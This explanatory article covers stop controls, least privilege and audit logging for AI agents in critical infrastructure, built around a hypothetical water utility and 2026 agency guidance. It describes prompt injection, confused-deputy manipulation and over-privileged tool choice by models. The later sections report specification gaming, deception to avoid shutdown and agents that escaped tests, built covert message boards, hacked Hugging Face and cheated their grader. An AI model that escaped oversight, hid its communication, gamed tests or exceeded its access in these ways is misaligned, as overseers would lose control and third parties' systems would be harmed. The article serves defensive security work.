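# Stop controls and audit logging for autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure

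## AI agents in critical infrastructure and the guidance written for them

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Operators of critical infrastructure, meaning essential water, power, transport, health and communications services, have begun to try such systems. An agent's mistake may lose data or money in an ordinary office, but at a waterworks it may alter the tap water, depending on what the agent can reach. Cybersecurity agencies in several countries have responded with guidance in which they ask operators to limit what agents can reach, to keep the ability to interrupt them, and to keep records from which an outsider can reconstruct what an agent did.

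### What an agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the most useful official account of an agent's parts. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote it with five partner agencies. The central part is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. If the model writes a request for yesterday's pump readings, the software runs the query and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. Anything the model can use in this way is a tool, such as a database, a mail account or a command line.

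Memory stores notes and earlier results so that the agent can work for hours or days. A planning workflow breaks a goal such as "minimise downtime for this server" into steps. A trigger, such as an alarm or a time of day, starts the agent without anyone typing a request. Credentials are the keys and tokens the agent uses to log in to other systems, and they largely determine which of its requests those systems accept. Some agents can also start sub-agents and give each one part of the job.

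A chatbot is little more than a model, while an agent can also use tools and act on the results. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) illustrates the difference with a task from chip design. A generative model can write a plausible block of circuit code, which an engineer then has to test. An agent writes the code, runs a simulation, finds the timing fault in the log and changes the code, repeating the process until the design meets its specification. The model's output therefore takes effect without an engineer checking it first.

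Plants have long used machines that act without step-by-step approval. A conventional chlorine controller, for example, measures the chlorine in the water, compares it with a target and speeds up or slows down a pump. It follows a rule written by engineers, responds the same way to the same readings and can control only that pump. Staff give an AI agent a goal but leave the method open, and the agent can combine any tools it has access to in sequences that nobody planned. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, notes that LLM engineers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Engineers can test a simple controller across its whole working range, which is impossible for a system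 that takes free text as input.

### From the office network to the dosing pump

Information technology (IT) means the computers that handle email, billing and maintenance records. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Industrial engineers commonly sort the two with the Purdue Model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the machinery. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI is typically used. The waterworks column below is an added illustration.

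| Level | What sits there | In a waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Business networks | Email, billing, work orders | LLMs and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past sensor readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 2 | Local supervision | The screens on which staff watch and adjust dosing | Early signs of equipment faults |
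| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that drives the dosing pump | Small predictive models for detecting anomalies or holding a safe state |
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, pump, valves | A source of training data |

The safety system is separate from these levels. It has its own sensor, simple logic and shutoff mechanism, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state (a condition in which it causes no harm) when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In a waterworks, this could be a second chlorine sensor with a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump. The protection depends on this separation, because if the safety system shares a sensor or network connection with the ordinary controls, a single fault or bad command can disable both.

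AI companies use the word "safety" broadly, but CISA and its partners reserve it for physical safety. They are unusually blunt about it, saying that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### Three uses and what a mistake can do

Agents pose the least risk when they only advise staff, because a wrong recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. Human review offers limited protection, however. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may miss problems that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

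An agent that acts on IT systems files work orders, buys parts or changes accounts, and its mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them. Staff can often reverse them from a backup, but some still affect the physical plant, though slowly. For example, if an agent wrongly closes a work order for a failing pump, the pump stays in service.

AI agents are most dangerous when they change the settings of a physical process. CISA and its partners call this kind of AI "active" and advise caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The effects may also be impossible to reverse. For example, water that has already left a plant cannot be recovered, even if an operator restores the correct setting within seconds.

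A hypothetical water utility combines all of these. Its agent reads sensor history from the historian, advises staff on what it finds, and writes work orders in the maintenance system. It may also adjust chlorine dosing by sending a new target to the supervisory system at level 2, which passes it to the controller at level 1. The utility treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 2 kilograms an hour. The agent reviews the dose every 15 minutes, so 250 cubic metres pass the dosing point between reviews. Too much chlorine makes water unfit to drink, and too little lets microbes survive.

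When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on securing agents, a filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999%, well above what today's agents offer, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). If that figure means the share of correct decisions, the utility's agent, which makes 96 dosing decisions a day, would get one wrong about every ten days at 99.9% and about every three years at 99.999%.

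### Where operators stand

Most of the AI uses that operators and vendors have described are advisory or on the IT side. According to a survey of the Purdue levels by CISA and its partners, predictive models run near the machinery, while LLMs typically stay on the business side, where they may use data exported from OT. Ghosh and Mittal's four electricity case studies fit this pattern. They cover power-system studies, substation lighting design, bills of quantity and an analysis of pricing at battery-swapping stations, which are all engineering-office tasks rather than live grid control.

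The evidence for water is thinner and comes largely from vendors. The real utility most like the imaginary one is the Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater treatment plants. Xylem, which makes water equipment, reports in *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* that the district has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, and has worked with other utilities on a shared agentic system. "Optimise" could mean that the AI recommends doses to staff or that it sets them itself. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, Xylem's software business describes agentic architectures as autonomous coordinators that interact with business systems, allow customisation by operators, and define which critical decisions need human validation.

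Sources with less of a stake in AI describe slower adoption in the water sector. *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 water and wastewater professionals published by the trade magazine WaterWorld in August, found AI adoption "almost nonexistent". The survey was about asset management, so it is weak evidence on treatment plants, but one would expect the easy uses to come first in asset management. In March 2026 the Water Research Foundation, a research funder, was still inviting studies of how utilities might overcome the barriers to adoption, in *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026). The sector's handbook on where agents work and where to avoid them is due in January 2027, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

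By contrast, CISA (2026) states that organisations increasingly integrate agents into "mission-critical environments", but it gives no figures. Both accounts can be true, since an operator may depend heavily on an agent in its IT department and have none in the systems that control its pumps.

### Three guidance documents

CISA made that statement on 1 May 2026, when it announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The six authoring agencies come from Australia, the United States (CISA and the National Security Agency, NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they address developers, vendors and operators of agents in turn. Their subject is agents in IT environments. For the governance of AI in OT they refer readers to the CISA principles of 2025. The text is general advice, with a disclaimer that it is not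 legal advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the dangers into five categories:

- **Privilege risks:** an agent holds more access than its task needs, or an intruder takes over that access.
- **Design and configuration risks:** the organisation sets the system up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour risks:** the agent acts in ways its designers did not intend, or an attacker steers it.
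- **Structural risks:** connections among agents, tools and outside data let one fault spread.
- **Accountability risks:** nobody can establish what caused an action or who answers for it.

The agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. For design and configuration, they imagine an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using permissions it obtained at start-up, although each request should have required a new check. Because the organisation has no firm barriers between its agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

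Their structural scenario can begin without an attacker. Several agents plan, retrieve information and execute tasks together, and a small flaw makes them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true. The equivalent at the imaginary water utility would be one sub-agent filling a gap in the sensor history with an invented reading, and another treating it as a measurement and changing the dose.

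*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* came out earlier, on 3 December 2025, and is addressed to plant owners and operators. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, with contributions from companies including BP and Cisco. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether it belongs in a given OT setting, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It advises operators to prefer pushing data out of the OT network over giving an AI system a standing connection into it, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners state that all actions under the document are voluntary. The document includes agents in its scope, but its monitoring example is a predictive maintenance system that can only read OT data.

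In October 2026, NIST published a third text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA. It uses "SI agent" to mean an AI agent in the ordinary sense. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, but left legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some federal agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

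Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies wrote the guidance after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST and its partners build them around the control incident, in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach the limits or oversight its operator set. A footnote gives the example of unauthorised movement of physical actuators, such as valves and motors.

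It is not clear enough whether a water utility should follow these practices. NIST and its partners wrote them primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". But when the NSA (2026) announced the same text on 20 October, it strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

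None of the three documents creates a legal duty; any binding obligation has to come from legislation or a regulator. Their advice is not fully consistent, and there is also a tension within the May document. In that document's introduction, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. A few paragraphs later, they advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

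The two are partly compatible, because a critical operator also has routine work, such as filing work orders for a leaking tap, that is low-risk anywhere. But supporting a mission-critical capability is hard to call low-risk, and the agencies later recommend that high-stakes actions require human approval as well as agreement among several agents. An operator who followed the introduction literally would have no such actions to approve. The agencies probably expected many organisations to use agents for riskier work than the introduction advises, and wrote the later controls for them.

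The May advice appears to rule out chlorine dosing by the utility's agent. In the December principles, CISA and its partners ask operators to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", which leaves room for a dosing change that a member of staff approves. The May advice does tell operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it sets no thresholds, so the utility has to decide whether a change of a tenth of a milligram per litre counts as low-risk.

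## Privilege risks: what an agent is able to do

In computer security, a privilege is permission to do something on a system, such as read a file, approve a payment or change a pump's setting. Privilege risk is the harm that an agent's access makes possible, whatever the agent is meant to do with it. The imaginary water utility runs a risk if it lets its agent change every setting in the plant, even if the agent has never made a mistake, because an intruder who takes over the agent could change those settings too.

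The usual remedy, least privilege, dates from the 1970s. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It considers an agent's action over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it, or if the task would succeed without it. For example, emailing a report to an outside laboratory is legitimate if staff asked for that, but excessive if they only asked for a chart.

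Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a chlorine controller, which only ever does one job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a fixed set of permissions covering every task an agent supports often exceeds what any single task requires.

### How access goes wrong

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name several forms of privilege risk. The simplest is excess access, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. Scope creep usually means that access grows through additions that each seemed reasonable, but the agencies also use the term for permissions that were too broad from the start. They warn that the problem spreads between agents, because an agent that fully trusts another inherits the consequences if someone compromises the trusted agent.

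A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into using its permissions on their behalf. When an AI agent is the deputy, it is allowed to take the action, so it passes a permission check. The manipulation succeeds because nobody checks whether the person behind the request is entitled to the result.

Attackers can steal an agent's credentials when an organisation leaves them unchanged for long periods, shares them among agents or protects them poorly. An attacker who has them can then impersonate the agent. Monitoring software may not detect this, because it flags departures from normal behaviour and the attacker is using a known account.

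Stale permissions, which a system checks once at start-up and then reuses, contributed to the problem in the agencies' support-ticket scenario. The agencies class both stale permissions and outdated lists of permitted tools as design and configuration risks.

The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these faults. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

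The audit logs looked legitimate because they accurately recorded the procurement agent doing its normal work, approving payments with a permission it held. To expose the fraud, the logs would also have needed to record what prompted each approval and where that prompt came from.

### The same faults at a waterworks

Suppose the water utility first gives its agent read access to the historian. Later an engineer adds write access so that the agent can repair a gap in the data, and nobody withdraws it. That is scope creep. By the end of the year, the agent's permissions might look like this:

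| Tool | Permission granted | Permission needed | Worst action the surplus allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | Read and write all records | Read the records relevant to the task | Replace chlorine readings with false ones, which staff then rely on |
| Maintenance system | Create, edit and close any work order | Create work orders | Close the order for a failing chlorine sensor, which stays in service |
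| Supervisory system | Write any setting, including alarm limits | Write the chlorine target, between 1.8 and 2.2 mg per litre | Set the target to 10 mg per litre and raise the alarm limit so that no alarm sounds |
| Email | Send to any address | Send to the utility's staff | Send plant diagrams and passwords to an outsider |
| Account administration | Create accounts and assign roles | None | Create a second account that still works after staff disable the first |

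The agent's surplus permissions on the supervisory system are the most dangerous. At a dose of 10 milligrams per litre, the plant would put 2.5 kilograms of chlorine into the 250 cubic metres of water that pass before the agent's next review, instead of the usual half a kilogram. The separate safety system should cut power to the pump well before then, provided that none of the agent's permissions extend to it.

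A confused deputy could arise from an ordinary work order. A contractor is allowed to file work orders but not to change dosing. In the comment field of one order, the contractor writes that chlorine is low at one reservoir and the target should go up. The agent reads the comment while planning and raises the target, and the supervisory system receives a valid command from an authorised agent.

If the agent shares a login with the shift staff, a thief needs only one password to act as any of them, and the utility cannot tell from its logs who changed a dose. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the same problem in companies that give all their employees one token, where replacing the token after a theft means updating every user's configuration. An attacker who copied the agent's own key could impersonate it and send chlorine targets from a laptop.

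Stale permissions could let an agent keep acting after staff suspend its rights. For example, if staff took a dosing pump out of service at 10 a.m. and suspended the agent's right to change the dose, the agent would still be able to change it if it had last checked its permissions at 8 a.m.

### How common the problem is

Excess access was widespread before AI agents came into use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, had more privilege than they needed. The measurements for agents come from office and software settings, so they are indirect evidence about waterworks.

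Authentication is often weak or missing on the servers that give agents their tools. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% required no credentials, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without holding the user's password. Most of the open servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. All 119 OAuth servers that the team could test fully had at least one flaw.

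*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth, though the two samples evidently differ. More alarmingly, across a pool of 640 servers, 687 tools were advertised as able to run operating-system commands with no authentication.

Wu and colleagues looked for excess access in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. Their automated detector flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly one in ten, as over-privileged. The detector did well, though not perfectly, on 200 skills labelled by hand. One flagged skill was supposed to chart the user's working hours from local records, but it also included instructions to send the report, along with network settings and command history, to an outside recipient.

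An agent may use a tool with more privileges than it needs, even when an operator has approved all of its tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task alone. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

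The models were more likely to use a powerful tool after a modest one failed. Yang and colleagues made the modest tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. Rates of powerful-tool use were among the highest for infrastructure tasks, reaching 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2, although "infrastructure" here meant work such as fixing cloud servers. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, found over-privilege across model families in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The models Yang and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

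An easy improvement is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by as much as half, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better than labels alone. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool was still only 51%, up from 19%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels to complement outside enforcement.

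### The recommended controls, applied to one request

Enforcement outside the model matters because a model can disregard an instruction. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted computer user, whose access the operating system restricts no matter what the user types. They tried 16 attacks on four popular open-source agent programs, and each program failed against at least one. OpenClaw, the best known, failed against all 16, and IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite, failed against seven. These are general-purpose assistants, tested mostly in their default settings, and an industrial product could be much more restricted. But all four ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, a mistake that an industrial supplier could repeat.

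The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that work whatever the model produces. Suppose the water utility's agent proposes raising the chlorine target from 2.0 to 2.1 milligrams per litre.

First, the agent has to prove which agent it is. The agencies advise giving each one its own cryptographic identity, for example a private key held by the agent's software and a matching public key in a registry. When the software connects, it uses the private key to sign a message containing fresh random data, and the receiving service checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old signature because the random data changes each time. Services should refuse any agent that is not in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

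The agent then needs a credential for the change itself. The agencies want credentials that cover only the resources and operations a job requires and that expire when the job is done. A stolen five-minute credential works for at most five minutes, whereas a stolen permanent password works until someone notices the theft and changes it. Short lifetimes also help the utility stop an agent, because the utility can decline to issue the next credential.

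Next, the request goes to a policy decision point, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses each action. A gateway in front of the supervisory system holds the request while the policy decision point checks it against the utility's rules. These might require that the agent's current task includes dosing, that 2.1 is within the permitted band, that the pump is in service and that a staff member has approved the change. The gateway forwards the command only if the request passes. Because every request is checked, a permission stops working as soon as staff withdraw it.

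This also prevents some confused deputy problems, if the request identifies both the agent and the person who asked. The policy decision point can then refuse a dosing change requested by a contractor. It cannot do so if the agent read the contractor's words in a work order comment, because nothing marks that text as anyone's command. Pirch and colleagues note that current language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

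The agencies suggest dividing the work among agents with roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator", which would help in that case. At the utility, a reader could query the historian and the work orders but change nothing, an orchestrator could plan without access to either, and an actuator could send chlorine targets but not see the work orders. The contractor's comment would then reach only an agent that cannot change the dose. But the reader might repeat the comment in its summary, so the utility should restrict what the agents pass to each other, perhaps to a number and a reason chosen from a fixed list.

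No agent should be able to change its own privileges, since one successful attack could then undo every other control. The agencies also want any authority one agent delegates to another to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. For the same reason, they would deny agents write access to their own logs.

Finally, network segmentation divides the network into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an attacker who takes over an office agent has no direct route to the dosing pump. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, explains how to segment a plant's network. Zero trust means that being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. Remote users should enter only through a jump host, a hardened computer that checks who they are. The document also describes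 setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, which would let the utility allow the agent to change the chlorine target but not the alarm limits.

### Old equipment

These controls depend on the receiving equipment verifying who sent a command, which much of it cannot do. According to CISA, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. A controller that uses an old, unprotected protocol will carry out any correctly formed command it receives, whether from the supervisory system or an intruder's laptop.

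CISA said in a February 2026 guide, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why so few plants use them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of interrupting the plant among the obstacles.

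For plants that cannot switch, CISA suggests wrapping the old protocol, which means putting a gateway in front of the controller to handle authentication for it. The utility's gateway would check the agent's signature and the policy decision, then pass on the plain command the controller understands. But as Help Net Security notes, wrapping protects nothing beyond the gateway's coverage, and anything connected on the controller's side can still set the dose. The utility should therefore put the gateway as close to the controller as it can, with few other devices behind it, and make sure the agent cannot run code on any of those devices. Otherwise, the agent could bypass the policy decision point.

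### Delay, outages and wrong refusals

Checking every request takes time, especially if a model has to judge what a task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, built a gate that reads a task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Published benchmarks that Noyan cites suggest a delay of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a small model, and 0.6 to 1 second before a larger commercial model starts to reply. A one-second delay hardly matters to an agent that reviews the chlorine dose every 15 minutes. It could matter inside the chlorine controller's feedback loop, but neither the agent nor the policy decision point should operate inside that loop.

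An outage is more serious. If the policy decision point fails, the gateway must either refuse all requests or allow them all. Refusal is better at the utility, because the conventional controller keeps dosing at the last approved target while staff take over. That target could become wrong if the incoming water changes, so staff need access that does not depend on the failed service. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests break-glass accounts, which are emergency logins with short lifespans and strict auditing. The utility should give these accounts only to people, because an agent that held one could bypass every check.

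The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a centralised policy decision point. This is somewhat at odds with CISA's advice that operators should not connect IT and OT identity systems directly, and should design each zone to sustain its critical functions alone. A utility could satisfy both by running one policy decision point for the office and another inside the plant, with consistent rules. The agent would then have a separate identity in each.

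Narrow permissions also lead to wrong refusals. Noyan tested the gate on tasks from an invented company with six departments. Exposure, weighted by severity, was 28% lower when each agent had only the permissions its department might need than when it had every permission. Adding the prediction for each task increased the reduction to 84%, which is a strong argument for setting permissions by task. But the gate withheld a permission that the task required in 21% of cases, and the 84% includes the exposure removed by those mistakes. Noyan had set a limit of 10% beforehand for enforcement in a real company.

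Staff could approve the exceptions by hand, but Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start accepting them all. Because the utility's agent does only a few kinds of work, it is easier for engineers to write the permissions for each kind themselves, without a predictive model.

### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

A policy decision point that evaluates each request separately can approve a series of requests that are harmful together. Suppose the utility's only dosing rule were that the target may change by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre at each review. An agent could then double the dose from 2 to 4 milligrams per litre in 20 reviews, or five hours, without breaking the rule. A fixed upper limit, such as the 2.2 milligrams per litre in the table, prevents this.

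Combinations across different systems are harder to catch. With only permission to create work orders, the agent could ask technicians to remove the main chlorine sensor for calibration and, in a second order, to remove the safety system's sensor the same afternoon. Both are routine maintenance, but together they leave the plant dosing chlorine with nothing to measure it.

Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions. The bans brought no measurable benefit while the predictive gate was working. When the gate was bypassed, they removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the severity-weighted permissions available to three departments, but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. These tests checked the whole set of permissions before a task began. Noyan concludes that such bans have to operate while the agent is working, and with more finely divided permissions.

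At the utility, that would mean refusing the second work order while the first is still open. Engineers can write this rule because they know that the two sensors back each other up, but they cannot foresee every harmful combination. The utility should therefore also give the agent no control over the safety system's maintenance, so that none of the agent's work orders can take that protection offline.

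## Behaviour risks: what an agent may do with its access

An agent can do harm even if its permissions are correct. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define behaviour risks as the ways in which agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". That definition could include almost any accident, so it helps to ask whether correct permissions would have prevented the harm. If so, the problem is a privilege risk. Otherwise, it is a behaviour risk.

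If the water utility's agent sets the chlorine target to 10 milligrams per litre, the fault lies in its permissions, which should have capped the target at 2.2. But suppose the utility asks the agent to keep chlorine costs down, and the agent holds the target at 1.8, the bottom of its permitted range, through a week of heavy rain, when the river water is dirtier and needs more chlorine. This saves the plant nearly 5 kilograms of chlorine a day, but microbes may survive the treatment. The utility cannot easily fix this by raising the lower limit, because 1.8 is enough in other weeks.

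The agencies' scenario of a patching agent combines both risks. An organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch to every device and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Firewall logs record network traffic, so deleting them could hide the insider's other activity.

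Correct permissions would have prevented this, since an agent that installs patches doesn't need to delete logs, although the agencies classify it as a behaviour risk. The behaviour risk is clearer if the agent must also delete old logs to free up disk space. It then needs the permission, and the harm depends on whether it treats a casual request from an unauthorised person as an instruction.

### How behaviour goes wrong

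Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies' example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from about a decade earlier that circled a racecourse, repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

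Training can strengthen an agent's habit of taking shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's attempts at a task when they score well. If a shortcut scores well, the model becomes more likely to take shortcuts. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

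Misread instructions can have similar effects. If a manager at the utility tells the agent to "clear the backlog of work orders", it might close them all without anyone doing the repairs. Clearer wording should fix this kind of misunderstanding, but it may not fix specification gaming, where the agent has a measurable target and the shortcut improves the measurement.

The agencies describe deception as actions that humans would interpret as deceptive, which avoids the question of what the agent intends. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown or restriction, or conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it. It might also behave better when it appears to be under evaluation, so if a utility tests an agent on a simulated plant, good conduct there is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in the real one.

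Agents may also combine tools in sequences nobody foresaw, as with the two work orders that would have removed both chlorine sensors on the same afternoon. The agencies warn that such sequences can turn minor errors into major ones.

Outsiders can manipulate an agent as well. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from. The agencies compare an agent under an attacker's control to an insider threat, because it can leak data or disable defences while seeming to work normally.

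Finally, errors can cascade among agents when one accepts another's false output as true. This weakens the agencies' recommendation to require several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes. If the agents share a model, or read each other's messages before voting, they may all make the same mistake.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST and its partners built their October 2026 guidance around the "control incident", in which an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to. Those limits include explicit or implicit policies, controls and security measures that define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An incident can occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects no outsiders.

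A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. An agent that requests too high a chlorine target once and is refused might only have made a mistake, but if it then looks for another route to the same controller, the utility should record a near-miss.

NIST and its partners call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so they treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. A footnote suggests that this is because a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

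Distinguishing an attack from an agent acting on its own is useful because the two call for different responses. After an attack, the utility has to find the attacker and shut them out, which existing security procedures cover. If the agent acted on its own, there is no attacker to shut out, and the agent could do the same again after staff have changed every password. An event can still be both, since an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without instruction has also caused a cybersecurity incident there.

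The definition gives odd results in some cases:

- **The uptime agent** causes a control incident when it disables security updates, because it defeats a security measure without instruction.
- **The patching agent** does not, because a malicious insider told it to delete the logs.
- **The chlorine-saving agent** breaks no explicit limit. Its action counts only if the utility has an implicit policy that safety comes before cost, as it surely does.
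- **The contractor's comment** from the previous section, which led the agent to raise the chlorine target, is the hardest. A malicious contractor is an adversary, so the action was instructed. An honest one is neither an adversary nor the operator, so exactly the same action becomes a control incident.

Staff may not know for days whether the contractor was honest, so it would be sensible to treat such an event as both kinds until they do.

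### Agents that left their tests

The best evidence that agents do such things comes from cybersecurity tests that AI companies and a government institute disclosed in summer 2026. The testers asked agents to break into simulated systems and retrieve a piece of hidden text, but some agents reached real systems.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. OpenAI had not allowed many of these agents to use the internet or communicate with each other. On 12 May, one of them left a note for others on an internal server that supplied software. Agents began using the server as a message board, and by 26 May an agent had also used it to reach the internet.

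OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the signs were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and internet access again.

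The agents then looked for the answers to their test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the actions they took between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the recorded actions ended after its security team cut network access.

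When Hugging Face published this on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. On 19 July, an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, it connected the tests to the agents Hugging Face had reported.

OpenAI attributes much of this to tasks the agents could not complete. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they went on attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the further attacks did not improve their score.

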